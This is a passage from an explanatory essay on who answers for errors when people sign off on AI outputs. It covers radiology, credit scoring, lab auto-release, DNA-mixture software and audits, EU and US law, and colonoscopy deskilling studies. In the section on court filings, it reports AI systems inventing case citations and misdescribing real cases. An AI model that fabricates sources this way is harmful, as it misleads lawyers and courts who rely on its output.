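Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But other people had designed a control room that misled them, and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described these wider problems, yet wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

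Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians had no way of knowing about an overdose unless a patient reported pain. By the time the press covered the story, months of investigation had placed the fault with the manufacturer.

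A radiologist is more exposed to blame than those technicians because the mammogram stays on file. Once people know where the cancer was, a faint shadow looks obvious, and they can easily believe she should have seen it.

Rules can make this worse. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A rule that a radiologist must check every output could have the same effect, since any error she missed would count as her failure to check properly.

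Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often people misplace blame in this way. She was also writing about public opinion, mainly in America, rather than court decisions.

### Justifying the tool and the oversight first

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that oversight rules can do harm even before an accident. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever was supposed to oversee the tools.

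He discusses the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from software whose workings were secret, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. He also discusses Detroit, where facial recognition software helped lead police to arrest the wrong man, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigators may well have been sloppy, but that doesn't show that the police should have been using the software.

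Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the oversight it plans will work. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The first stage would make it harder for an institution to plausibly claim ignorance. A hospital that has to write down why it expects its radiologists to catch the software's mistakes can't say later that it never considered the question. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as evidence. The MASAI trial would support using AI in screening, but it did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The evidence can also go out of date when the software is updated, so approval shouldn't be permanent. The second stage suits police forces and benefits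 offices better than hospitals, because patients don't usually vote on what equipment a hospital uses.

On the strict view, an agency should remove its reviewers if it can't show that they improve decisions. One objection is that the people affected may then have nobody to appeal to. A man who loses his benefits because a database error mixed up his record with his brother's needs to reach someone who can listen to him and correct it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want people to have "a place to turn to" when things go wrong.

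But the person who hears appeals needn't be the one who signs every decision. A small team with time and the authority to reverse decisions could help this man more than a reviewer who approves 800 cases a day. The team would help a woman with a false all-clear far less, because she doesn't know there is anything to appeal. A screening service therefore needs to do its checks before it sends the letter.

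Complaints also need to reach people who can act on them. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships between the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. If the software confuses a man with his brother and the appeals team corrects his record without telling the developers, the software may keep making the same mistake with other people.

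### Does accountability make people check better?

Besides fairness, another reason to hold a reviewer responsible for the result is that she may check more carefully if she knows she will have to justify it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), an experiment in which people did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce errors in the same way.

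It therefore matters what people have to answer for in practice. Suppose a hospital sends each radiologist a monthly report of how many mammograms she has read, while a missed cancer comes to light perhaps a year later. Her job description may make her accountable for accuracy, but she has to explain her speed much more often.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, notes that there is surprisingly little research on how it works between people and machines.

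Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort and quality, but can make decisions worse when people try to anticipate what somebody else would prefer. An auditor whose manager questions her only when she overrules the software may learn to agree with it. This is a further reason to question acceptances as well as overrides, and it is fairest to judge both on the evidence the reviewer had at the time.

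### Who is to blame for one missed cancer?

Gitau asks whether the clinician, the developer or the institution is responsible when a diagnosis made with AI harms a patient, and considers the question unresolved. There may be no general answer, but responsibility is often easier to assign in particular cases.

Suppose a woman with dense breast tissue has a mammogram. The software marks nothing on the image, and a radiologist signs it off as clear after 36 seconds. Fourteen months later, a doctor diagnoses cancer at a spot where the mammogram shows a faint distortion. An inquiry establishes the following facts.

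| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, the software missed 30% of cancers in dense tissue and 10% in other tissue. Only an appendix to the manual gave these figures | It could have displayed a warning on every mammogram with dense tissue |
| Hospital | It had the manual, but nobody read the appendix | It could have tested the software on its own past cases, or given women with dense tissue two readers |
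| Manager | Two radiologists had told him in writing that 100 mammograms an hour left no time to search unmarked images | He could have slowed the pace |
| Reviewer | Dense tissue can hide cancers from anyone. She didn't know that the software was three times as likely to miss them there | She could have looked for longer or asked a colleague, but the queue would have grown |

The developer is clearly to blame, because it knew about the weakness and could easily have displayed a warning. The hospital didn't know, but it could have found out by reading the manual, so its ignorance is a poor excuse. An opinion piece in FedScoop argues that governance begins with choices such as what to buy, long before anyone reviews an output. Here, the hospital made its mistake before the woman had her mammogram.

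The manager knew that his radiologists were rushing and could have let them slow down. But if the hospital's board had set the pace and refused his request to change it, he would have had much less control, and most of his share of the blame would belong to the board. He would still have to explain why he didn't warn anyone else.

The radiologist's case is the hardest to judge, because everybody now knows where to look. The inquiry could slip the mammogram into an ordinary session for ten of her colleagues, with the same software and 36 seconds per case, without telling them it is a test. If eight find the distortion, she probably fell below the usual standard, but if only two do, most of her colleagues would have missed it as well. The inquiry could then give the mammogram to ten others with no time limit. If seven of those find it, the pace probably explains much of the miss. Ten readers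 are too few for precise conclusions, but even a rough comparison is fairer than asking one expert who already knows the answer.

The reviewer would be seriously to blame if she had been given five minutes and an on-screen warning about dense tissue but had never opened the second view. The manager's pace would then have had nothing to do with the miss, and the developer would have given the proper warning. If she had skipped the second view without any warning on the screen, her carelessness would not excuse the developer's failure to warn her. Several people can each be fully to blame for their own part, but someone has to decide who pays how much compensation.

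Or perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The developer might have displayed the warning, the hospital might have tested the software and provided two readers, and both readers might have searched carefully for a distortion that hardly anyone could have seen. The woman would then have nobody to blame, but the hospital would still owe her an honest account of what happened and how often it happens.

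## Who must sign and who is liable

Somebody may have to compensate the woman whose cancer went undetected even if nobody was to blame, because a manufacturer can be liable for defective software even when its engineers were careful. A radiologist who signed carelessly, however, may owe nothing if an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference to the woman's health. Separate professional rules cover who signs and what that person must be able to check. Several of the European rules were still changing in December 2026.

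### Competent overseers under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what the provider builds, while Article 26 covers the deployer's use of it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

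Article 26 neither requires the overseer to sign anything nor makes her liable. The duty belongs to the hospital, which would breach it by choosing a radiologist with no training in the software or no authority to disregard it. The article doesn't define "support", but 36 seconds per mammogram seems too little to qualify.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that firms tend to treat an organisation chart as proof of compliance. A chart may show that a radiologist has authority, but not that she is competent. A hospital would do better to keep her training record, her results on cases with known answers, and the rota that shows how fast she had to read images.

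The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short for screening. The woman in the earlier example learned of her cancer fourteen months after her mammogram, and by then a hospital that had kept only six months of logs might be unable to show what the software had displayed. But Article 26 also requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, so a screening service should probably keep them for several years.

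Deployers don't have to comply yet. Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus postponed their duties to the same dates as providers' duties, which for mammography software would normally mean August 2028. The amending law on EUR-Lex also exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that installs mammography software in 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without coming under Article 26.

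Deployers already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. They no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

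In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the ban by having an employee approve each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

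The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone counted as making the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score it had not calculated and probably didn't understand, while the agency that did understand the score would have no duty under Article 22.

The judgment sets no percentage for drawing strongly on a score, and a bank's refusal rate alone may not show how much it relies on one. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores may rely on the score no more than a bank that refuses 70, because its staff may have read every applicant's payslips and found that the score was usually right. The bank's decisions on applicants with low scores but excellent payslips would be more informative. If it refuses nearly all of them too, its staff are adding very little. Automation bias can therefore have a legal consequence, because the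 approval of an employee who always follows the score may not keep the scoring outside Article 22. The case was about credit, but lawyers could apply the same reasoning to a fraud score or a ranking of job applicants.

The European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 in November 2025. An early draft by the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026, the Council announced that it had agreed its negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with Parliament can start only once Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

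### The new Product Liability Directive

A patient who sues a radiologist or a hospital usually has to show that somebody was careless. If she sues the manufacturer of a defective product, she doesn't have to show carelessness, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly applies this rule to software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

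A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect software to find every cancer, so a missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. The woman's claim would be stronger if the provider knew that its software missed 30% of cancers in dense tissue and mentioned this only in an appendix, because better warnings would have changed how the hospital used the software.

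She can't inspect the software herself, so the Directive makes it easier for her to prove her claim. If she presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) sets out. If the provider refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, and the provider must show that it wasn't.

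The provider also cannot pay the patient less because the radiologist should have caught the mistake. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer owes the full amount even if somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm. It may later recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to use the reviewer as a moral crumple zone, at least for compensation.

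The Directive covers harm to people but not money lost through bad decisions (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so a shareholder who loses money because audit software overlooked a fraud can't claim. It also covers damage to property and to data that the owner doesn't use only for work. Companies can't claim. A man whom the police hold overnight after a false fingerprint match can't claim for the lost night, although he might be able to claim if it caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

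The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Directive continues to cover older products, and the two regimes will coexist for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the same kind of software missed two women's cancers on the same day, the women could therefore have different rights, depending on when each hospital's version reached the market.

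Member states had to pass their own laws by 9 December. In late October, Germany was well advanced but Spain was at an early stage. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, although its government expected to meet the deadline. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed treating software similarly in October, but its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and it expects to report late that year.

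The EU has no matching law for claims that depend on somebody's fault, and the Commission withdrew a proposal for one in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

### Italy's rules for professionals and the police

Under Italy's Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025, professionals such as lawyers and accountants may use AI only to support their work. Their own intellectual contribution must predominate, and they must tell clients in plain language which systems they use. In health care, the law leaves the decision to the doctor.

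It is unclear how a court would measure predominance. Suppose an AI system drafts a 30-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends three hours changing two clauses. Her work predominates if the court counts hours but not if it counts pages. A better test would be whether she made the choices that matter to the client, such as who bears the loss if a delivery is late.

A decree that took effect on 30 September 2026 adds stricter rules for the police and for high-risk systems. Designated staff must review an AI output and leave a traceable record of the review before the police rely on it in a decision about a person, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The decree also makes it a crime to omit the required safeguards and oversight measures from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. Managers who failed to arrange any oversight could therefore be criminally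 liable, and so could anyone who carried it out badly.

In civil cases, the decree lets people harmed by an AI system ask for evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly against the insurer.

### Recommendations a doctor can review

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a software program's recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates the program as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

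For example, a program might suggest a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys work poorly. If it shows the blood test and the guideline it applied, the doctor can check both. Another program might show only "high risk of sepsis", based on sixty measurements that it combines in a way the doctor can't follow. She then has to trust it or assess the patient herself.

The test is whether a doctor could review the basis, so software can pass even if busy doctors never open the guideline. Like any explanation, the stated basis also omits relevant factors that were not included in the program's analysis.

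Mammography software doesn't qualify for this exemption, however well it explains its marks, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. The FDA therefore regulates it as a device. The agency revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but both conditions are set by law.

A doctor can be sued for malpractice whether or not the software she uses is exempt. An American jury usually has to decide whether she did what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. If a hospital employs her, it may have to pay for her mistakes.

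### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects that decision. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Versions of the case differed in what the AI had found and in whether jurors learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

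| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and its all-clears are sometimes wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but many of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

When the AI found a problem that the radiologist missed, she was much more likely to lose the case than if she had used no AI. When the AI missed it too, any advantage over using no AI was small enough to be due to chance. Information about the AI's errors clearly helped her in the brain-bleed case, but the evidence that it helped in the lung-cancer case was weaker.

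Jurors have good reason to want that information. In the earlier screening example, only 54 of the 1,000 women whose mammograms the software marked had cancer. A radiologist who dismisses a mark is therefore nearly always right, but only the wrong dismissals reach court. If jurors learn only that the AI marked the cancer, they may greatly overestimate how strong a warning the radiologist had.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had earlier asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard treatment than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment in favour of standard treatment did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

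Both experiments suggest that jurors may punish a doctor for disagreeing with software that turns out to be right. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to recall every woman whose mammogram the software marks, which would protect the radiologist but put healthy women through unnecessary tests. However, the participants read short accounts on their own, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often radiologists would lose in court.

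### A signature on each result, or on the rule

Many testing laboratories, including forensic ones, follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Its 2017 edition requires someone to review and authorise results before the laboratory releases them, and the report normally identifies that person. The laboratory must also decide in advance who is competent to do this.

Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, have their own standard, ISO 15189. Its 2022 edition also requires review before release, but lets a laboratory automatically release results that meet criteria it has approved in advance. The laboratory must validate the criteria before use, review them regularly and recheck them after changes that could affect how they work. The staff responsible for releasing results must understand the criteria, and the laboratory must be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

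Suppose a laboratory measures potassium in 1,000 blood samples a day. Very high or low potassium can stop the heart. The laboratory's computer releases a result if it meets all of these criteria:

- it is between 3.0 and 6.0 millimoles per litre
- it differs from the patient's last result by less than 1.0
- the sample has few burst red cells, which leak potassium
- the latest control samples gave the expected values.

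If 900 results pass in a day and a scientist would have needed 30 seconds to read each one, the rule saves her seven and a half hours. She can use some of that time on the other 100.

No one signs the 900 results individually. The person who approved the rule has to answer for it by showing how she chose and tested the limits, which is more demanding than glancing at 900 ordinary numbers.

Individual review would often add no safety. If a nurse swaps the tubes of two patients with normal potassium, the computer releases two wrong results, but a scientist would have released them too because neither number looks odd. A mistake in the rule itself is much more dangerous. If a technician types the upper limit as 60 instead of 6.0, the computer could release life-threatening values all night without alerting the scientist, who would have noticed the first one. The laboratory can limit this danger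 by running test results with known answers through the rule after every change.

A service that lets software clear mammograms without a radiologist would need similar arrangements, but its rule would be much harder to approve. A scientist can read the four criteria for potassium and see why each is there. The rule "clear every mammogram with a score below 5" is shorter, but it is hard to tell how the software arrived at the score. Whoever approves it must rely almost entirely on tests of the software, ideally run on the service's own past cases.

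### The analyst's choices in DNA-mixture software

A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, in unequal amounts and partly damaged. Probabilistic genotyping software analyses such mixtures and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if, for example, the suspect contributed than if he didn't. As with a scan, the prior odds matter. If the other evidence puts the odds that he contributed at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 10,000 raises them to only 10 to 1. Even if he contributed, he may have touched the handle on an innocent visit.

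Sallavaci's *Algorithms on Trial* explains that the software performs hundreds of thousands of calculations that nobody could do by hand. But the analyst chooses how many people contributed to the mixture and which two explanations to compare, and both choices can change the answer greatly. For example, the ratio might be 2 million if the alternative contributor is an unrelated stranger but only 500 if he is the suspect's brother, because brothers share much of their DNA. If the defence says that the brother used the door, the larger figure is based on the wrong comparison, even though the software calculated it correctly.

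The analyst can't vouch for every calculation, so she relies on the laboratory's validation of the software for those. But she must be able to justify her own choices and explain how different ones would affect the result. She must also know the software's limits. Current programs can routinely handle mixtures from up to four people, and some can handle five or six.

Sallavaci cites technical guidance that the software is a tool that assists the analyst and doesn't replace her review before she reports. Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, argues that such a review requires more than a signature at the end. The scientist should be able to explain what the tool did, recognise when it might be wrong, challenge it, and describe how it influenced her thinking. The last requirement is the hardest, since people are often unaware of such influence. A record of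 her view, written before she saw the result, would be more reliable than her memory.

Some critics think likelihood ratios should not be used in criminal trials, because jurors may treat the number as the answer to whether the suspect is guilty. Sallavaci replies that this misunderstands the expert's role, which is to report the strength of the scientific evidence and leave the question of guilt to the court. This is right in principle, but it protects the suspect only if somebody clearly explains the difference to the jury.

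### Challenging a machine's output in court

A defendant may want his own expert to examine the software, but American courts have disagreed about how much access to allow. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* reports that a Californian appeal court declined to make a developer hand over its source code, the instructions that make up the program, in the Chubbs case in 2015, while a New Jersey court ordered disclosure under a protective order in Pickett in 2021. Source code can reveal a programming error, but it can't show whether the analyst chose the right number of contributors. The expert needs the data from the sample and the analyst's settings to check that.

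Rule 702 already requires expert testimony in federal courts to rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In the 2021 Gissantaner case, a federal appeal court allowed evidence from a DNA-mixture program. Afroze criticises the decision for not requiring separate error rates for mixtures of different complexity. A program could be very accurate with two contributors and much less accurate with five, and an average error rate over both would not help a jury.

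A party can sometimes avoid such scrutiny by presenting the machine as a source of leads. In a 2021 Virginia case, the court treated a facial recognition match as a lead that a detective had then confirmed. Afroze objects that the detective's judgement came after the match and was anchored to it, so it wasn't an independent identification.

A proposed Rule 707 would deal with a different gap by holding machine output offered without an expert witness to the same reliability standards as expert testimony under Rule 702. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not law, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

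Rule 707 would change little for a DNA analyst who testifies, because Rule 702 already covers her testimony. It would matter more if a prosecutor gave the jury a printout without an expert. One objection is that the rule could encourage parties to do without experts, since they would know which standard the printout had to meet. The jury would then have nobody to question about the choices behind the result.

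### The partner who signs an audit

A company's auditors give an opinion on its accounts as a whole. Under the international auditing standard ISA 220 (Revised), the engagement partner, who leads the audit, takes overall responsibility for its quality. She must be involved enough throughout the audit to know that the team's significant judgements are sound. Before the firm issues its report, she must be satisfied that there is enough evidence for the opinion. In the UK, she signs the report in her own name on behalf of the firm.

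The person who signs can't check everything herself. Suppose software examines 2 million accounting entries and flags 400, which her team then investigates. She might look closely at 20 of the 400, but she also needs to ask who chose the threshold that left the other 1,999,600 unflagged, and whether anybody tested if the software finds the kinds of fraud likely in this company. If she doesn't know, her team's careful investigation of the 400 doesn't justify her signature.

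ISA 220 lists automation bias among the tendencies that can distort an auditor's judgement. In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI that works through a hypothetical tool and sets out what auditors should document about such tools, without prescribing a method. In a review published at the same time, the FRC found that the six largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. The partner may therefore have to rely on a tool whose benefits her firm hasn't measured.

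If the audit misses a fraud, the company may sue the firm, and the regulator can penalise both the firm and the partner. The software's provider is better protected than the maker of medical software, because the new Product Liability Directive excludes companies' claims and purely financial losses. The firm would usually have to claim under its contract with the provider, which may limit what it can recover.

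### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers who cite cases that an AI system invented have found it very hard to shift responsibility to the system. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up and stood by them when the court asked questions. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases.

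The High Court in London dealt with two such cases together in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who fail to check their research could face anything from a public reprimand to proceedings for contempt of court.

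A month later, in Johnson v. Dunn, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The other two had put their names to the filings without checking the citations. The judge didn't penalise their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes.

Personal responsibility is easy to justify here because the check is quick and nearly certain. A lawyer who spends two minutes looking up each of 40 cases will know in 80 minutes which of them exist. A radiologist could look at a mammogram for 80 minutes and still miss a cancer. But looking up a case shows only that it exists. The lawyer has to read it to learn whether it supports her argument, and an AI system can misdescribe a real case as fluently as it can invent one.

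### The settings compared

| Setting | Who signs or approves | What they must be able to check | Who else can be liable | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram read with AI | Radiologist, for each result | The images, the earlier scans and the software's known weaknesses | Hospital; provider, if the software is defective | Article 26 of the AI Act applies from August 2028; new product rules for software marketed after 9 December 2026 |
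| Routine blood test | Authorised staff, for the release rule | How the rule was tested and whether it still works | Laboratory; maker of the equipment or software | ISO 15189 (2022) allows automatic release |
| DNA mixture | Analyst, for each report | The number of contributors, the two explanations and the limits of the software | Laboratory; its validation also has to withstand challenge | ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) in use; US Rule 707 only proposed |
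| Credit decision based on a score | Lender's employee, if anyone | Whether other evidence outweighs the score | Lender and scoring agency | SCHUFA judgment stands; changes to Article 22 of the GDPR under negotiation |
| Company audit | Engagement partner, for the whole opinion | The team's main judgements and the reasons for trusting the tool | Audit firm | ISA 220 (Revised) in force; FRC guidance available |
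| Court filing | Lawyer, for each document | That every case exists and supports the argument | Colleagues who also signed; sometimes the firm | Courts already impose penalties |

The main difference between these settings is whether a person answers for each result or for the process that produces it. The lawyer answers for each citation, while the scientist who approves the potassium rule answers for a method that releases thousands of results she never sees. The audit partner signs one opinion, but it rests on 2 million entries, so she mostly answers for a process. The DNA analyst does both, since she answers for her own choices in the case and depends on the laboratory's validation for the rest.

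Holding a signer responsible for each result is fair when she can check it properly in the time she has. When she can't, holding someone responsible for the process makes more sense, provided that person has the power to change it and must produce evidence that it works. The radiologist with 36 seconds per mammogram is in the worst position, because the rules treat her as if she could check each result, while the manager who sets her pace signs nothing.

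## Keeping reviewers skilled and testing whether they catch errors

Even with ten minutes for each mammogram, a radiologist can correct the software only if she can still recognise a cancer it has missed. She learned to do that by reading thousands of images herself. If software takes over much of the searching, she gets less practice at recognising cancers.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that such skills can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can draw boxes around anything suspicious in the video during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. When the rate is higher, fewer patients develop bowel cancer later.

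Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises their design. Once a centre had the software, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

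They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. But these were so rare that the study could have missed a change of up to about half.

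The fall came after AI was introduced, but other things may have changed over the same months. The share of women, for example, dropped from 62% of patients in the earlier group to 55% in the later one. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the later rate and can't explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences like this one, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Zhou points out that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. If a busy winter had cut that time from nine minutes to seven, the rate could have dropped without anyone losing skill. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

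A comparison with centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped. If their rates had also dropped by 6 points, the software would not be the cause. Budzyń and colleagues later wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

They also raised the possibility that trials overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients when they use AI and in 28.4% when they don't, so AI adds 1.6 points. If using AI has already lowered their unaided rate to 22.4%, a trial that compares the two will show a gain of 7.6 points, 6 of which only make up for the skill doctors lost by using AI.

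### Whether the loss lasts

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which the national registry records without waiting for laboratory results.

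| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial rules out only a large lasting loss. Some harm from the software could also have gone undetected among the seven less experienced doctors, because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase and all seven were still learning.

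Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were tested during a period when they used AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian trial never measured unaided performance during the AI phase, so it can't show whether the doctors kept their skill throughout or lost some and regained it.

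Other studies are also fairly encouraging. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later examinations among doctors who had trained with AI, but it compared only six doctors.

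The evidence so far makes it unsafe to assume, without checking, that experienced doctors will keep their skill at colonoscopy when they work without AI, though it doesn't show that AI generally makes doctors worse at it.

### Regular unaided cases

The usual proposal is to switch the software off now and then. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommended scheduled practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation. It also recommended that hospitals audit doctors' results with AI separately from their results without it.

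They think some loss of practice is harmless. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel, which the software can't do for her. They call this skill reallocation. It becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the abilities she will need if the software is missing, faulty or misleading.

Another letter in the same exchange proposed sessions without AI for trainees, who could otherwise never acquire the skill. Neither letter reports a test of the remedy. The Norwegian doctors' results after the software was removed are consistent with unaided work restoring skill, but nobody has shown how many unaided cases are enough or whether one day a month helps.

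Unaided practice can also harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. At those rates, doctors would miss adenomas in roughly one more patient over a day of 12 unaided examinations. Other studies found no such benefit from AI, and if they are right, unaided practice does patients little harm. Practising on recorded cases avoids the problem, but watching a video gives no practice with the camera.

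A radiologist who records her own reading before she sees the software's answer practises on every case, and the patient still gets the software's help. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may preserve skill, although it did not improve the physicians' results in their heart-sound experiment. It also takes more time, and nobody has yet followed doctors for long enough to know whether it preserves their skill.

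Separate audits need a lot of cases. A doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could easily score anywhere from 19% to 37% in 100 examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one in a single doctor's detection rate, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the drop and another 820 from after it. A hospital can therefore track a whole department this way, but it needs a set of cases with known answers to test one doctor.

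### Twice as many changes to review

Practice won't help reviewers who have no time to apply what they learned. Software companies record every code change and who reviewed it, which makes it unusually easy to see what happens when machines produce more for people to check.

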